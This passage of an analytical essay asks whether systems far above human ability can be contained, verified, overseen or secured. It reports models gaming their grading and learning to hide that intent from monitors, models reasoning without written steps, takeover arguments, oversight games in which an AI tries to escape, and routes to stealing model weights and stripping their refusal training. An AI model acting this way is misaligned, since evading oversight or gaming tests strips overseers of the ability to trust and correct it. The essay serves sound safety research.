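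### What the theorem leaves open

Undecidability is a feature of an infinite collection of questions, never of a single question. This is the core of *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. The response gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Anyone who reads the program can predict everything it will do. Likewise, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

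A slightly longer program shows what proof adds to testing. It reads a whole number, zero or above, subtracts 1 until the number reaches zero, and prints "done". Nobody could test it on every number, because there are infinitely many, but a short proof covers them all. Each subtraction makes the number smaller by 1, so it must reach zero, and the code only contains instructions to read, compare, subtract and print. The program therefore always stops, and its only output is the word "done".

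Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the point about particular programs, so they assumed that a superintelligence can run any program. CSER answers that engineers could build one that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program too, but people have reasons for choosing what to work on. The reply is logically sound but less reassuring about current practice, since AI agents already write and run large amounts of new code, and a system that couldn't do so would be quite unlike the ones companies are selling. CSER also warns that refuting the impossibility argument doesn't make AI predictable in practice.

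Another weakness in the definition of containment is that it requires the control strategy to let every harmless action through. A gatekeeper that blocks whatever it cannot verify is easy to write and never lets anything harmful past, though it also blocks some harmless programs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out exactly what such a gatekeeper can guarantee. It can admit every program on some checkable list and refuse the rest. One existing method, proof-carrying code, admits only programs that arrive with a proof of their own safety. But any reliable rulebook leaves out some safe programs, including one of roughly the rulebook's own length. So the theorem limits how much useful work people can get from a perfectly safe gatekeeper, but doesn't rule one out.

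That sacrifice could be large, because even a very short program can be impossible to check by any known method. Pérez-Acle describes one that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. A test that ran the program for a million steps found nothing wrong, but the program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when the paper appeared in November 2026.

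Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe, and a test of 128 steps caught every unsafe one. He also tested checkers against programs written to defeat them, which work out what the checker will conclude and then do the opposite. Every checker that took a shortcut failed, and the only one that succeeded ran the program for the whole time allowed. These failures are more worrying than the success with random programs is reassuring, because random programs are a poor guide to a superintelligence that wants to get past its overseers. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues make a similar point in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), an early version of their paper. They note that people use phones every day without any proof that they are safe, and nothing terrible has happened, but it is not obvious that the same "practical safety" would extend to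 a superintelligence.

### Systems built to stop

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts the theorem and concludes that developers should stop trying to check arbitrary systems after building them. It proposes that they start from a few components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. This yields infinitely many systems, each proven to have the properties. A later version of the paper came out in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

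They also want every system to stop after a fixed number of steps. A language model already does this when its developer limits the length of its answers. The guarantee disappears when someone runs the model in a loop as an agent, so the loop needs its own limit. Once a system is certain to stop, a filter can check each output before release and replace anything it rejects with a harmless default.

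This avoids the theorem, but a decidable question can still be infeasible to answer. For a model that takes inputs of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of ordinary text, an exhaustive check would cover 2^1000 cases, or roughly 10^301. The same problem applies to the objection that real computers have finite memory and so fall outside Turing's proof. Melo and colleagues reply that checking a finite computer this way takes a much bigger computer, which would itself be unchecked.

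The filter avoids the exhaustive check, but it needs a function that decides whether an output is acceptable. The paper assumes this function exists and acknowledges that defining it would be the main difficulty in practice. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, the function would have to identify which advice hurts people.

### Yampolskiy's wider case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He draws on several fields, including computability theory. He also puts the burden of proof on those who believe the control problem has a solution, since nobody has published a proof that it does.

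Part of the case for impossibility depends on what "control" means. Yampolskiy argues that people can't have both safety and control, however much or little the AI relies on its own judgement. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. A car under explicit control stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. One that interprets the order sensibly pulls over where it is safe. A third guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next services, and a fourth takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for orders. The passenger decides less as the car's judgement improves.

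Haider, at Cambridge, also argues that complete control is unattainable. Complete control here means that an AI's actions are fully predictable and that it fully adheres to safety requirements. Haider bases the argument on five limits: incompleteness, indeterminacy, unverifiability, incomputability and incorrigibility.

CSER's reply answers the part of this argument that depends on undecidability. The part that depends on incompleteness has a similar answer. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, so a verifier will fail to certify some AI systems that are safe. But a cautious gatekeeper already accepts that it will reject some safe systems, since it needs a proof only for those it approves.

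Predictability is also the wrong standard, because people need a few guarantees about a superintelligence more than they need to foresee everything it will do. Nobody can predict the moves of a chess program that beats every human, but a few lines of code can restrict it to legal ones. The car example is harder to answer, because people would still have to decide how much judgement to hand over, whatever guarantees they had. Yampolskiy is right that nobody has proved control to be achievable, which supports caution but doesn't show that control is impossible.

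### Safety by proof

Some researchers want to supply the missing proof. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark, 2023) argues that people could require even an AI they don't understand to prove that its recommended actions are safe. No system can prove a mathematical falsehood, however intelligent it is. Checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it is very hard, so a weak checker can catch a much stronger system's false proofs.

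Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, developed the idea into a framework with three parts. Take an AI that designs DNA sequences for a laboratory to make:

- The safety specification states in mathematics which effects are acceptable. Here it might put an upper limit on the risk that someone could use a sequence to make a pathogen or a toxin.
- The world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. Here it would relate molecular structures to disease. Without one, a proof can cover only what the AI outputs, when people care about what happens afterwards.
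- The verifier checks the AI against the specification, using the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit. It might be a full proof or a firm upper limit on the probability of failure.

The framework grades each part by how much safety it would provide. Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no numerical guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary testing, including automated attempts to make the system fail, falls in the lower half of the scale, and only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees.

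Writing the specification is hard because people disagree about which borderline cases words like "harm" cover. Developers could specify something easier to measure, but a capable system that optimises for a stand-in may find ways to satisfy it while doing the harm it was meant to prevent. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a specification has to be highly accurate when the AI is good at planning. They suggest that AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates give different results. That would help people notice mistakes, but they would still have to choose which candidate to accept, and a proof that the system meets it would not reveal any mistakes they had missed.

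The world model raises a different problem because it has to include people. The framework's proponents doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand. They propose listing a range of things people might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. But the wider that range is, the fewer useful actions will pass.

Small errors in the model also add up. If the model has a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a plan of 10,000 steps, an error rate of one in 10,000 gives a lower bound of only about 37%. Cutting the error rate to one in a million raises the bound to 99%.

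Some critics object that the world is too complex to model well enough to verify that an AI is safe. Proponents of this kind of verification reply that an AI able to carry out a complicated plan against humanity must depend on accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. But an attacker needs to predict only the consequences of one plan, while the verifier's model has to cover every plan the AI might try. The AI's own model might also be impossible for people to inspect. The proponents' other reply is stronger. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires writing them down where others can challenge them.

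Research on world models in 2026 has made some progress but hasn't removed the objection. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to methods that can learn a model and measure how far its simplified version differs from the original. But *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, warns that accurate prediction alone doesn't establish safety. Errors can also enter through the system's observations, memory or the way it carries out actions, and later updates can make them persist.

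### What cheaper proofs change

The largest public test of this approach is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In 2024 it planned to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified gatekeepers. The programme has since given up part of that aim. In May 2026 its director, Ammann, explained in *Safeguarded AI* that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models into tools for writing and checking proofs.

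The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, where specifications are easier to write. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight projects, with £22 million in total funding, that will test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. The targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

There is a good precedent in an earlier project by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which components with formal proofs withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Such proofs have been rare because the effort required rises steeply with the size of the system. Ammann expects AI to change this. The logic is promising because if an AI writes the proof and a small, trusted program checks it, nobody has to trust the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the checker may need only a few hundred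 lines of code, and they expect the cost per system to fall once researchers have good specifications and methods to reuse.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make the specification or the assumptions more accurate. As proof-writing scales up, Ammann writes, trust concentrates there, and people have to audit both carefully. A correct proof can still miss an attack that its assumptions left out, and attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the hardware. Ammann also leaves open whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030, which affects how much they can help.

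AI-written proofs could therefore greatly improve security well before anyone can prove a superintelligence safe. An operating system has a fairly clear job, and engineers can state what it must never do. A superintelligence that runs companies or advises governments has no comparable specification, and the 2026 programme includes no attempt to write one.

### Which claim survives

The claim that no safeguard is possible is the least supported of the four meanings of "no safeguard suffices". The theorems rule out a perfect checker for all programs, but a developer needs only a safe design for one system. Nobody has produced such a design, so the claim could still be true, but the halting problem can't justify a permanent ban.

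The claim that no adequate safeguard is known still holds. Researchers working on formal guarantees describe serious difficulties with all three parts they need, including verification at scale, and their largest programme has moved to narrower targets.

The claim that nobody could show that a safeguard works is partly right. A proof can show that a system meets a specification within a model, but it can't show that the model matches the world or that the specification captures what people care about. Developers would need other evidence for both, including evidence that people can still judge the work of a system far more capable than they are.

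No theorem can settle the objection that building superintelligence would be wrong even under perfect control. Formal methods would make this objection more pressing, because somebody would have to write the specification that everyone else lives under.

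## Whether alignment and oversight work on systems far above human ability

The argument for a prohibition begins with the premise that a system far above human ability could cause an irreversible catastrophe. The catastrophe could kill everyone who might have repaired the damage. It could also leave people alive but unable to correct the system, because the system had copied itself to computers they didn't control, or because hospitals and power grids depended on it so heavily that switching it off would itself be a disaster.

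History offers some support for this worry. An essay on historical analogies, *Precedents for the unprecedented*, argues that a much smarter and better organised newcomer typically rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself, and that the earlier inhabitants cannot undo the result. The history is stronger evidence that people rarely recover lost power than that the smarter side wins it. Conquering states often had better weapons, or carried diseases new to their victims, without being any cleverer than the people they conquered. This leaves open whether an AI's aims would conflict with people's, and whether superior intelligence would be enough for it to prevail.

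### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, think it would have such aims and would prevail. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues roughly as follows.

1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and nobody can read the system's aims off the numbers.
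2. Hard tasks reward persistence. A system that keeps pursuing a goal and works around obstacles succeeds more often, so training produces systems that do this.
3. The resulting goals will not be the ones the developers wanted. Many different goals lead to the same good behaviour during training and come apart only later, in new situations.
4. Whatever its goals are, a superintelligence could pursue most of them better with more energy and materials, and without people who might switch it off or build a rival. It would not need to hate anyone.
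5. In a conflict it would win, probably by means that people had not foreseen.
6. Developers have to succeed on the first try. Every system they can safely experiment on is too weak to take over, and the first one that is strong enough will differ from those in ways they have not tested.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

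They illustrate the third step with evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for sweet food because it was a good source of energy. Their descendants invented sweeteners that have the taste without the energy. Nothing in the ancestors' lives could have distinguished a liking for sweetness from a liking for energy. Similarly, training might not distinguish a system that cares about people from one that cares about something that merely coincided with pleasing them.

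The example shows that trained aims can differ from intended ones, but not by how much. The difference may be limited, since people who drink diet cola still eat meals. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence could pursue its aims much further than people can pursue theirs, so even a small difference might end badly. That is plausible, but it means the third step is not enough without the fourth and fifth.

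The leading arguments that AI systems would seek power treat power as useful for a very wide range of goals. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the formal theorems offered in support of this idea do not establish it. Even if some extra power is useful for almost any goal, it doesn't follow that seizing all power is. A failed attempt could leave the system with nothing, so a system with modest aims might do better by not trying.

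*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* defines a takeover attempt as rational only if the AI sees at least a realistic chance of success. Safeguards can therefore help even if alignment fails, by making an attempt look hopeless to the AI. But this deterrent weakens as the system becomes more capable, and the argument for a prohibition is about very capable systems.

A more optimistic essay, *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?*, uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that a misaligned system would probably cooperate with people or avoid them instead of subjugating them. It bases this on how groups of "mutually-powerful agents" tend to end up coexisting. The comparison would fail if people had little power relative to the AI. Both this essay and the deterrence argument therefore depend on how much power comes with intelligence.

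### Whether intelligence alone brings power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that superhuman capability brings much less power than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. They regard "superintelligence" as a confused idea because it mixes capability, which is how well a system performs tasks, with power, which is its ability to change the world.

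A person born today has much the same brain as a person born 50,000 years ago but can cross an ocean in an afternoon, because of tools, accumulated knowledge and institutions. AI is one more tool, so the contest would be between an AI and people who have their own AI systems, as well as courts, banks and armies, rather than between an AI and unaided human brains.

People also decide what an AI can access. Narayanan and Kapoor list many forms of control besides alignment: auditing, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when its behaviour passes a limit, and "least privilege", or giving each program only the access its task requires. The technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their prediction that a growing share of people's jobs will consist of working with AI and controlling it. They favour policies that make society more resilient over ones that restrict who may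 have AI, because they think restriction concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

One reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accuses them of moving too quickly from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Its author thinks they are deeply wrong to believe that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. (The author nonetheless accepts some of their policy conclusions, on the ground that the West needs strong AI for its own defence.)

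Narayanan and Kapoor's point about tools also supports the other side. Our ancestors slowly invented the tools that made them powerful, using the intelligence that Narayanan and Kapoor say is not the source of power. A system much better than people at inventing and using tools could acquire power the same way, though it would still need experiments, factories and time. These requirements make a sudden takeover less likely than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, but they are less reassuring about what might happen over several years.

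Companies currently withhold little power from their models. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay calling for stronger safeguards and international coordination, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) writes that today's reasoning models operate computers, collaborate with people and each other, and carry out research projects. Companies gave models this access because it makes the models useful, and they will have the same reason to give more capable models more access.

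Narayanan and Kapoor are right that skill at tasks does not automatically turn into power, which is a good reason to reject the near-certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative requires people to keep deciding sensibly how much power each system should have. To do that, people need to know what the system is trying to do, or at least notice when it misbehaves.

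### Training on judgements people can no longer make

Developers align models largely by rewarding behaviour that people approve of. The model produces several answers, and human raters, or other models trained to imitate them, pick the best. Training then makes answers like that one more likely.

Training a model on human ratings rewards answers that raters approve of, and these are the better answers only if raters can tell good from bad. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers in which one is right and the other only looks right. If they choose the right one nine times in ten, training mostly rewards being right. If they can only guess, the model learns nothing about the difference. If the wrong answer is more convincing and they choose it six times in ten, training rewards the model for misleading them, and more training makes the problem worse.

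Raters might be in that position if they had to compare two designs for a new kind of reactor that were far beyond anything they had studied. They could ask for explanations, but they would judge those in the same way.

For some tasks, developers can replace human opinion with an automatic test, such as whether a program runs correctly. Models then learn to satisfy the test. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, reported that frontier reasoning models often game their grading in real coding environments, and do so in complex ways, according to a summary quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique*. The paper also found that penalising models when a monitor caught this behaviour helped at first, but that too much of this training taught them to hide their intentions while they continued to cheat.

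Cheating on a programming test is a small-scale example of the third step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, since the developers wanted working programs and got high scores instead. A model that cheats this way is not plotting against anyone, and the finding is little evidence of whether it has lasting aims of its own. The researchers could recognise the cheating because people could read the programs, but nobody knows how many cases went unrecognised.

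The problem was still open in December 2026. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that "alignment is not solved" and point to recent incidents, including one during testing at their own organisation, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

Researchers have known for years that people would eventually be unable to judge the work of more capable AI systems. In 2023 a team at OpenAI tried to study this problem in advance by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels, including the mistakes. The strong model would end up no better than its supervisor if it merely copied the labels, but it might do better if it used what it had already learned to avoid repeating the mistakes.

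The team measured how much of the gap between the supervisor's score and the strong model's potential score was recovered. If the supervisor scores 60% and the strong model could have scored 90% with perfect labels, a result of 75% recovers half the gap. With their best method, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor came close to GPT-3.5's performance on a set of language tasks. Results were much poorer on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, their closest test to real alignment training.

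This was encouraging, but the team acknowledged that the comparison had weaknesses. GPT-4 had been trained on a great deal of human writing about the tasks, whereas a superintelligence might work on problems that no person has written about. It might also become so good at predicting human errors that it learned to reproduce them.

In 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which had hoped to build an AI that could do alignment research itself. That idea is still being pursued. Other researchers worked on the theory of when a strong model trained by a weaker one comes to outperform it. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research started from the more pessimistic assumption that alignment had failed, and asked whether weaker, trusted models could still keep a stronger one from doing harm.

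### Measuring oversight with games

Scalable oversight means methods that let weaker overseers supervise stronger systems. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often it would succeed as the systems grew stronger. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard that tries to catch or prevent bad behaviour and a Houdini that tries to get away with it. Language models played both parts.

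They scored the players with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)). Equal ratings give each player a 50% chance. A Houdini 400 points ahead is ten times as likely to win as to lose, so the Guard wins about 9% of the time.

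Each model had one rating for its skill as a Guard in a particular game, one for its skill as a Houdini, and one for its general ability. The general rating came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The researchers then asked how quickly skill in each game rises with general ability.

They expected the relationship to have three stages. Below some minimum, a model cannot play at all, and being slightly cleverer makes no difference. Above the minimum, skill rises in a straight line with general ability. Eventually the model plays perfectly, and further intelligence doesn't help. They tested this with a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting at 1 and then moving to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Even a superintelligence could not play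 better than a model that has found this strategy. The models' results followed the three stages, with some deviations among the weaker ones.

The four games that stood in for real oversight gave mixed results.

| Game | The Guard's job | Who gained from greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a secret killer in their group | Both sides, the villagers more | 13.5% |
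| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side after two models argue | The judge; the debaters hardly at all | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot a hidden flaw in a short program | Mostly the model inserting the flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | The monitor; the AI hardly at all | 9.4% |

The gap in the last column is in general ability, so the percentages depend on how general ability translates into skill at each game. Debate has by far the highest percentage, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, so at this gap the judge does hardly better than chance. Wargames has the lowest percentage even though greater ability helped only the monitor, presumably because the escaping AI started so far ahead.

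The estimates already allow for nested oversight, which is the main hope for supervising a superintelligence. People start with a model they trust and use it to check a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes the Guard for the next. Each Guard faces a smaller gap in ability, but every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

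In two invented games, each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill to either side. In the first game, a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability are evenly matched. In the second, the Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability, perhaps because the task is much easier to check than to cheat on.

| Gap in general ability | Even game, one step | Guard-friendly game, one step | Guard-friendly game, best nesting |
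|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9.1% | 50% | 58% (2 steps) |
| 800 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 33% (4 steps) |
| 1,200 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 19% (6 steps) |

In the middle row of the Guard-friendly game, a single step leaves the Houdini 800 points ahead in general ability. The Guard's advantage cancels 400 of those points, and the Guard wins 9.1% of the time. With four steps, each Guard faces a Houdini only 200 points more able, so the same advantage puts the Guard 200 points ahead. Each Guard then wins 76% of the time, and all four win 33% of the time. Nesting more than triples the chance of success, but oversight still fails about two-thirds of the time.

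When both sides improve at the same rate, nesting lowers the Guard's chance of winning. Splitting a 400-point gap into two gaps of 200 gives the Guard a 24% chance at each step, and so a less than 6% chance of winning both. Engels and colleagues prove this result generally for such games. Nested oversight can therefore only build on an advantage the overseer already has.

The risk of permanently losing control accumulates if people have to repeat the process. If developers make one attempt a year and each has a 10% chance of ending in permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control falls below 50% within seven years. A 50% chance of keeping control for a century would require a yearly risk of about 0.7%.

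None of these percentages is a forecast for superintelligence. The hidden flaws were simple and often obvious to a person, and the escaping AI only described what it would do. The models cheated because the researchers told them to, and a model that had learned to cheat during training might behave quite differently. Two advanced debaters might collude to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other's mistakes. The researchers tested only a single step of each kind of oversight and calculated the results of nesting, so they could not see how a mistake at one step would affect the next.

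The games leave out some things that would help the overseers. A real company can combine several checks, restrict what the system can access, and take longer over a decision than a game allows. The games also used models from early 2025 or before, and someone who built better Guards today might get better results.

The calculations for the four games also assume that skill keeps rising in a straight line forever, which may be their most important assumption. If an oversight task has a ceiling, as the counting game and checking a formal proof do, a modest overseer can reach perfect play and stay there however clever the other side becomes. Judging whether a proposed law will make people's lives better probably has no such ceiling, and a superintelligence would spend much of its time on questions like that. Optimists about oversight need ways to turn such questions into ones with a ceiling.

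### Reading a model's reasoning

An overseer who cannot judge a result might still judge how the model arrived at it. Today's models make this easier than expected. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only a limited amount in a single step of computation. To solve a harder problem, it writes down an intermediate result, reads it back in and continues from there, much as a person does long division on paper. Researchers call these notes the chain of thought, and anyone with access can read them.

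Monitorability is how reliably people can tell what a model is doing and why. In 2025, researchers from several organisations described models' written reasoning as a promising but possibly fragile opportunity for safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper Geoffrey Hinton endorsed. At the end of that year, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far better than watching its actions and outputs alone, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which suggested they would also be bad at disguising it.

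The evidence since then has mostly been less reassuring. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) examines how each stage of building a model at OpenAI affects this kind of oversight. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Developers track its progress with perplexity, a score that falls as its predictions improve. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

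The lower a model's perplexity, the better it could later reason without writing anything down. Developers can't simply remove the cause, because the purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity. This relationship is also one reason for the proposals to use perplexity as a limit on new models. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. They caution that both of their measures, how well a model reasons without writing and how well it controls its written reasoning, are imperfect proxies for monitorability.

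Measurements made outside OpenAI show the same pattern. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out their working. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only 6-minute problems. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the user draganover gathered further evidence that the link with perplexity is strong and asked every leading laboratory to publish its own figures.

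A model's architecture also matters for oversight. In September 2026 Hashim described a report that OpenAI had built Astra in a new way that could make its reasoning harder to follow. Greenblatt said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

Over the same period, AISI tracked several properties that make models monitorable. Taylor and colleagues found that many of them are weakening across successive models, some faster than AISI had expected. This doesn't show that models conceal dangerous plans in ordinary use. A model that can reason without writing down its steps isn't necessarily hiding anything, and an AI agent on a long task may still need to write down much of its reasoning.

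The trend may also be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries information about its eventual answer. The training uses no monitor, so it does not teach the model to satisfy one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, and all three improved. Monitors also became better at predicting unsafe answers from models with undamaged reasoning.

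This is real progress, and it is evidence that monitorability can improve. The method makes the notes more informative, but it does not remove a model's ability to work without them. OpenAI's own results also suggest that any single finding may not last. In March it found that control over written reasoning fell as post-training increased, but in November it found that reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, can increase that control.

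Even perfectly honest notes help only if the reader can follow them, and a superintelligence might need concepts that no reader has.

### A faithful adviser that thinks a thousand times faster

Anthony Aguirre argues that people would lose control even if alignment succeeded and a superintelligence sincerely tried to do what its makers wanted. *Keep the Future Human* described superintelligence as something that people "absolutely will not control", and Aguirre's later essay, *Control Inversion*, sets out the reasons.

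Aguirre says that meaningful control requires people to be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre gives three arguments that people could not control a superintelligence in this way. First, they would be competing against something faster and better at strategy than they are. Second, even a perfectly aligned system would be too fast and too complex for them to direct in any real sense. Third, companies and countries racing each other will keep handing over decisions to the system, because checking everything slows them down. Aguirre concludes that the system would absorb its owners' power instead of adding to it.

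The second argument concerns alignment. Aguirre gives the example (also discussed in the newsletter Import AI) of a chief executive who runs 50 times slower than the company. In the time the executive works a 40-hour week, each employee works 2,000 hours, about a full working year. The employees may be entirely loyal, but the executive's instructions are always months out of date.

In a more extreme case, a health minister has a completely faithful adviser that thinks a thousand times faster than the minister. In the hour the minister spends reading a report, the adviser gets 1,000 hours of thinking time, or about six weeks without a break. If it needs one decision from the minister for every hour of its own time, the minister has 3.6 seconds for each. At ten minutes each, the minister could consider only six of every thousand decisions.

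Much of Aguirre's list still holds in this case. Because the adviser is faithful, it accepts new goals, keeps within its limits and stops when told to. But the minister can no longer understand most of what it does, so the power to override is of little use. The minister may reverse any decision but has no independent way of knowing which ones to reverse. In practice the minister will look at the six decisions that the adviser flags, so the adviser's view of what matters determines which decisions the minister reviews.

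The minister can order the adviser to wait, and a faithful adviser will wait. The minister would then keep control but give up most of the benefit of the adviser's speed. Speed therefore produces the inversion only when waiting is too dangerous, for instance because another country's adviser is not waiting or because an epidemic is spreading. This means Aguirre's argument about alignment depends mostly on his argument about racing.

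The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer raises a different problem in *Ant-aligned humans*, one that waiting would not solve. A superintelligence would probably have options that people could not have imagined and that fit their concepts badly. Conitzer compares this to ants that somehow had the chance to align humans with ant interests. An ant might think to ask for food and a dry nest, but it could not say whether it approved of a nature reserve funded by a tax on pesticides. Likewise, the health minister could spend years considering a proposal that fit human concepts this badly and still not know what approving it would mean.

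A natural reply is that people routinely delegate to those who know more than they do. Patients do not understand their surgeons' decisions, and few pension savers could explain what their fund manager does. Ministers rely on officials who know far more about each subject and who choose which papers ministers see. Narayanan seems comfortable with much more delegation than this. According to *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, he has described a foreseeable future in which chief executives leave most of their big decisions to AI systems. On this view, a minister who chooses an AI adviser, sets its goals and can dismiss it has the only kind of control ministers have ever had.

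The reply is good up to a point, since it shows that Aguirre asks for more control over AI than people have over most of the institutions they live with. But people trust surgeons for reasons that may not apply to AI. A patient can get a second opinion from a surgeon who trained elsewhere and thinks at the same speed. Hospitals can compare how many patients survive. Surgeons who do badly can lose their licences, and others can quickly replace them.

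The minister might get a second opinion from a different AI, but if both learned from similar data they might share the same mistakes. Comparing results would work for hospital waiting times, but much less well for a reform whose effects take twenty years to appear. Replacing the adviser would be easy in the first year but much harder once the officials who used to do the work had retired and nobody had trained their successors. A government that anticipated this could pay to keep some of the officials on.

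## Whether such systems could be kept secure

If people cannot judge a system's work or follow its reasoning, they might still be able to secure it. Security has to stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. It also has to stop the model itself from getting out of the environment where its developer runs it. Many of the same tools serve both purposes, but a thief has to find a way into the developer's systems, whereas the model already runs on them, and its developer has usually given it a computer to work with.

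### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why RAND worries more about the weights than the training data or the code. Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing, data and expertise, and GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Someone who steals the weights can skip all of that, but they still need the model's basic design, which is easier to steal than the weights and might be possible to work out from them. They also need enough computing to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words).

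Most safeguards no longer apply once a model's weights are stolen. The developer's monitoring runs on its own servers, so it does not cover a stolen copy. The copy does keep its training to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can undo that with more training. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that the thief could then distribute the unrestricted version at scale. Thieves also do not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that give companies a reason to be careful, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

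Theft of model weights is a problem for every level of a safeguard ladder, but especially for a conditional halt at the top. Suppose a developer reaches its highest threshold, stops as its policy requires, and spends two years on alignment. It still has the weights of the model that crossed the threshold. If someone steals a copy in the first month, they can use it without waiting for better safeguards.

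### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and governments, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. These include guessing a password, bribing an employee, tampering with equipment before it arrives, and seizing the building by military force. RAND then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop. The SL5 measures below come from *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of a standard for the highest level.

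| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, records of who had access |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits built into hardware on how fast data can leave |
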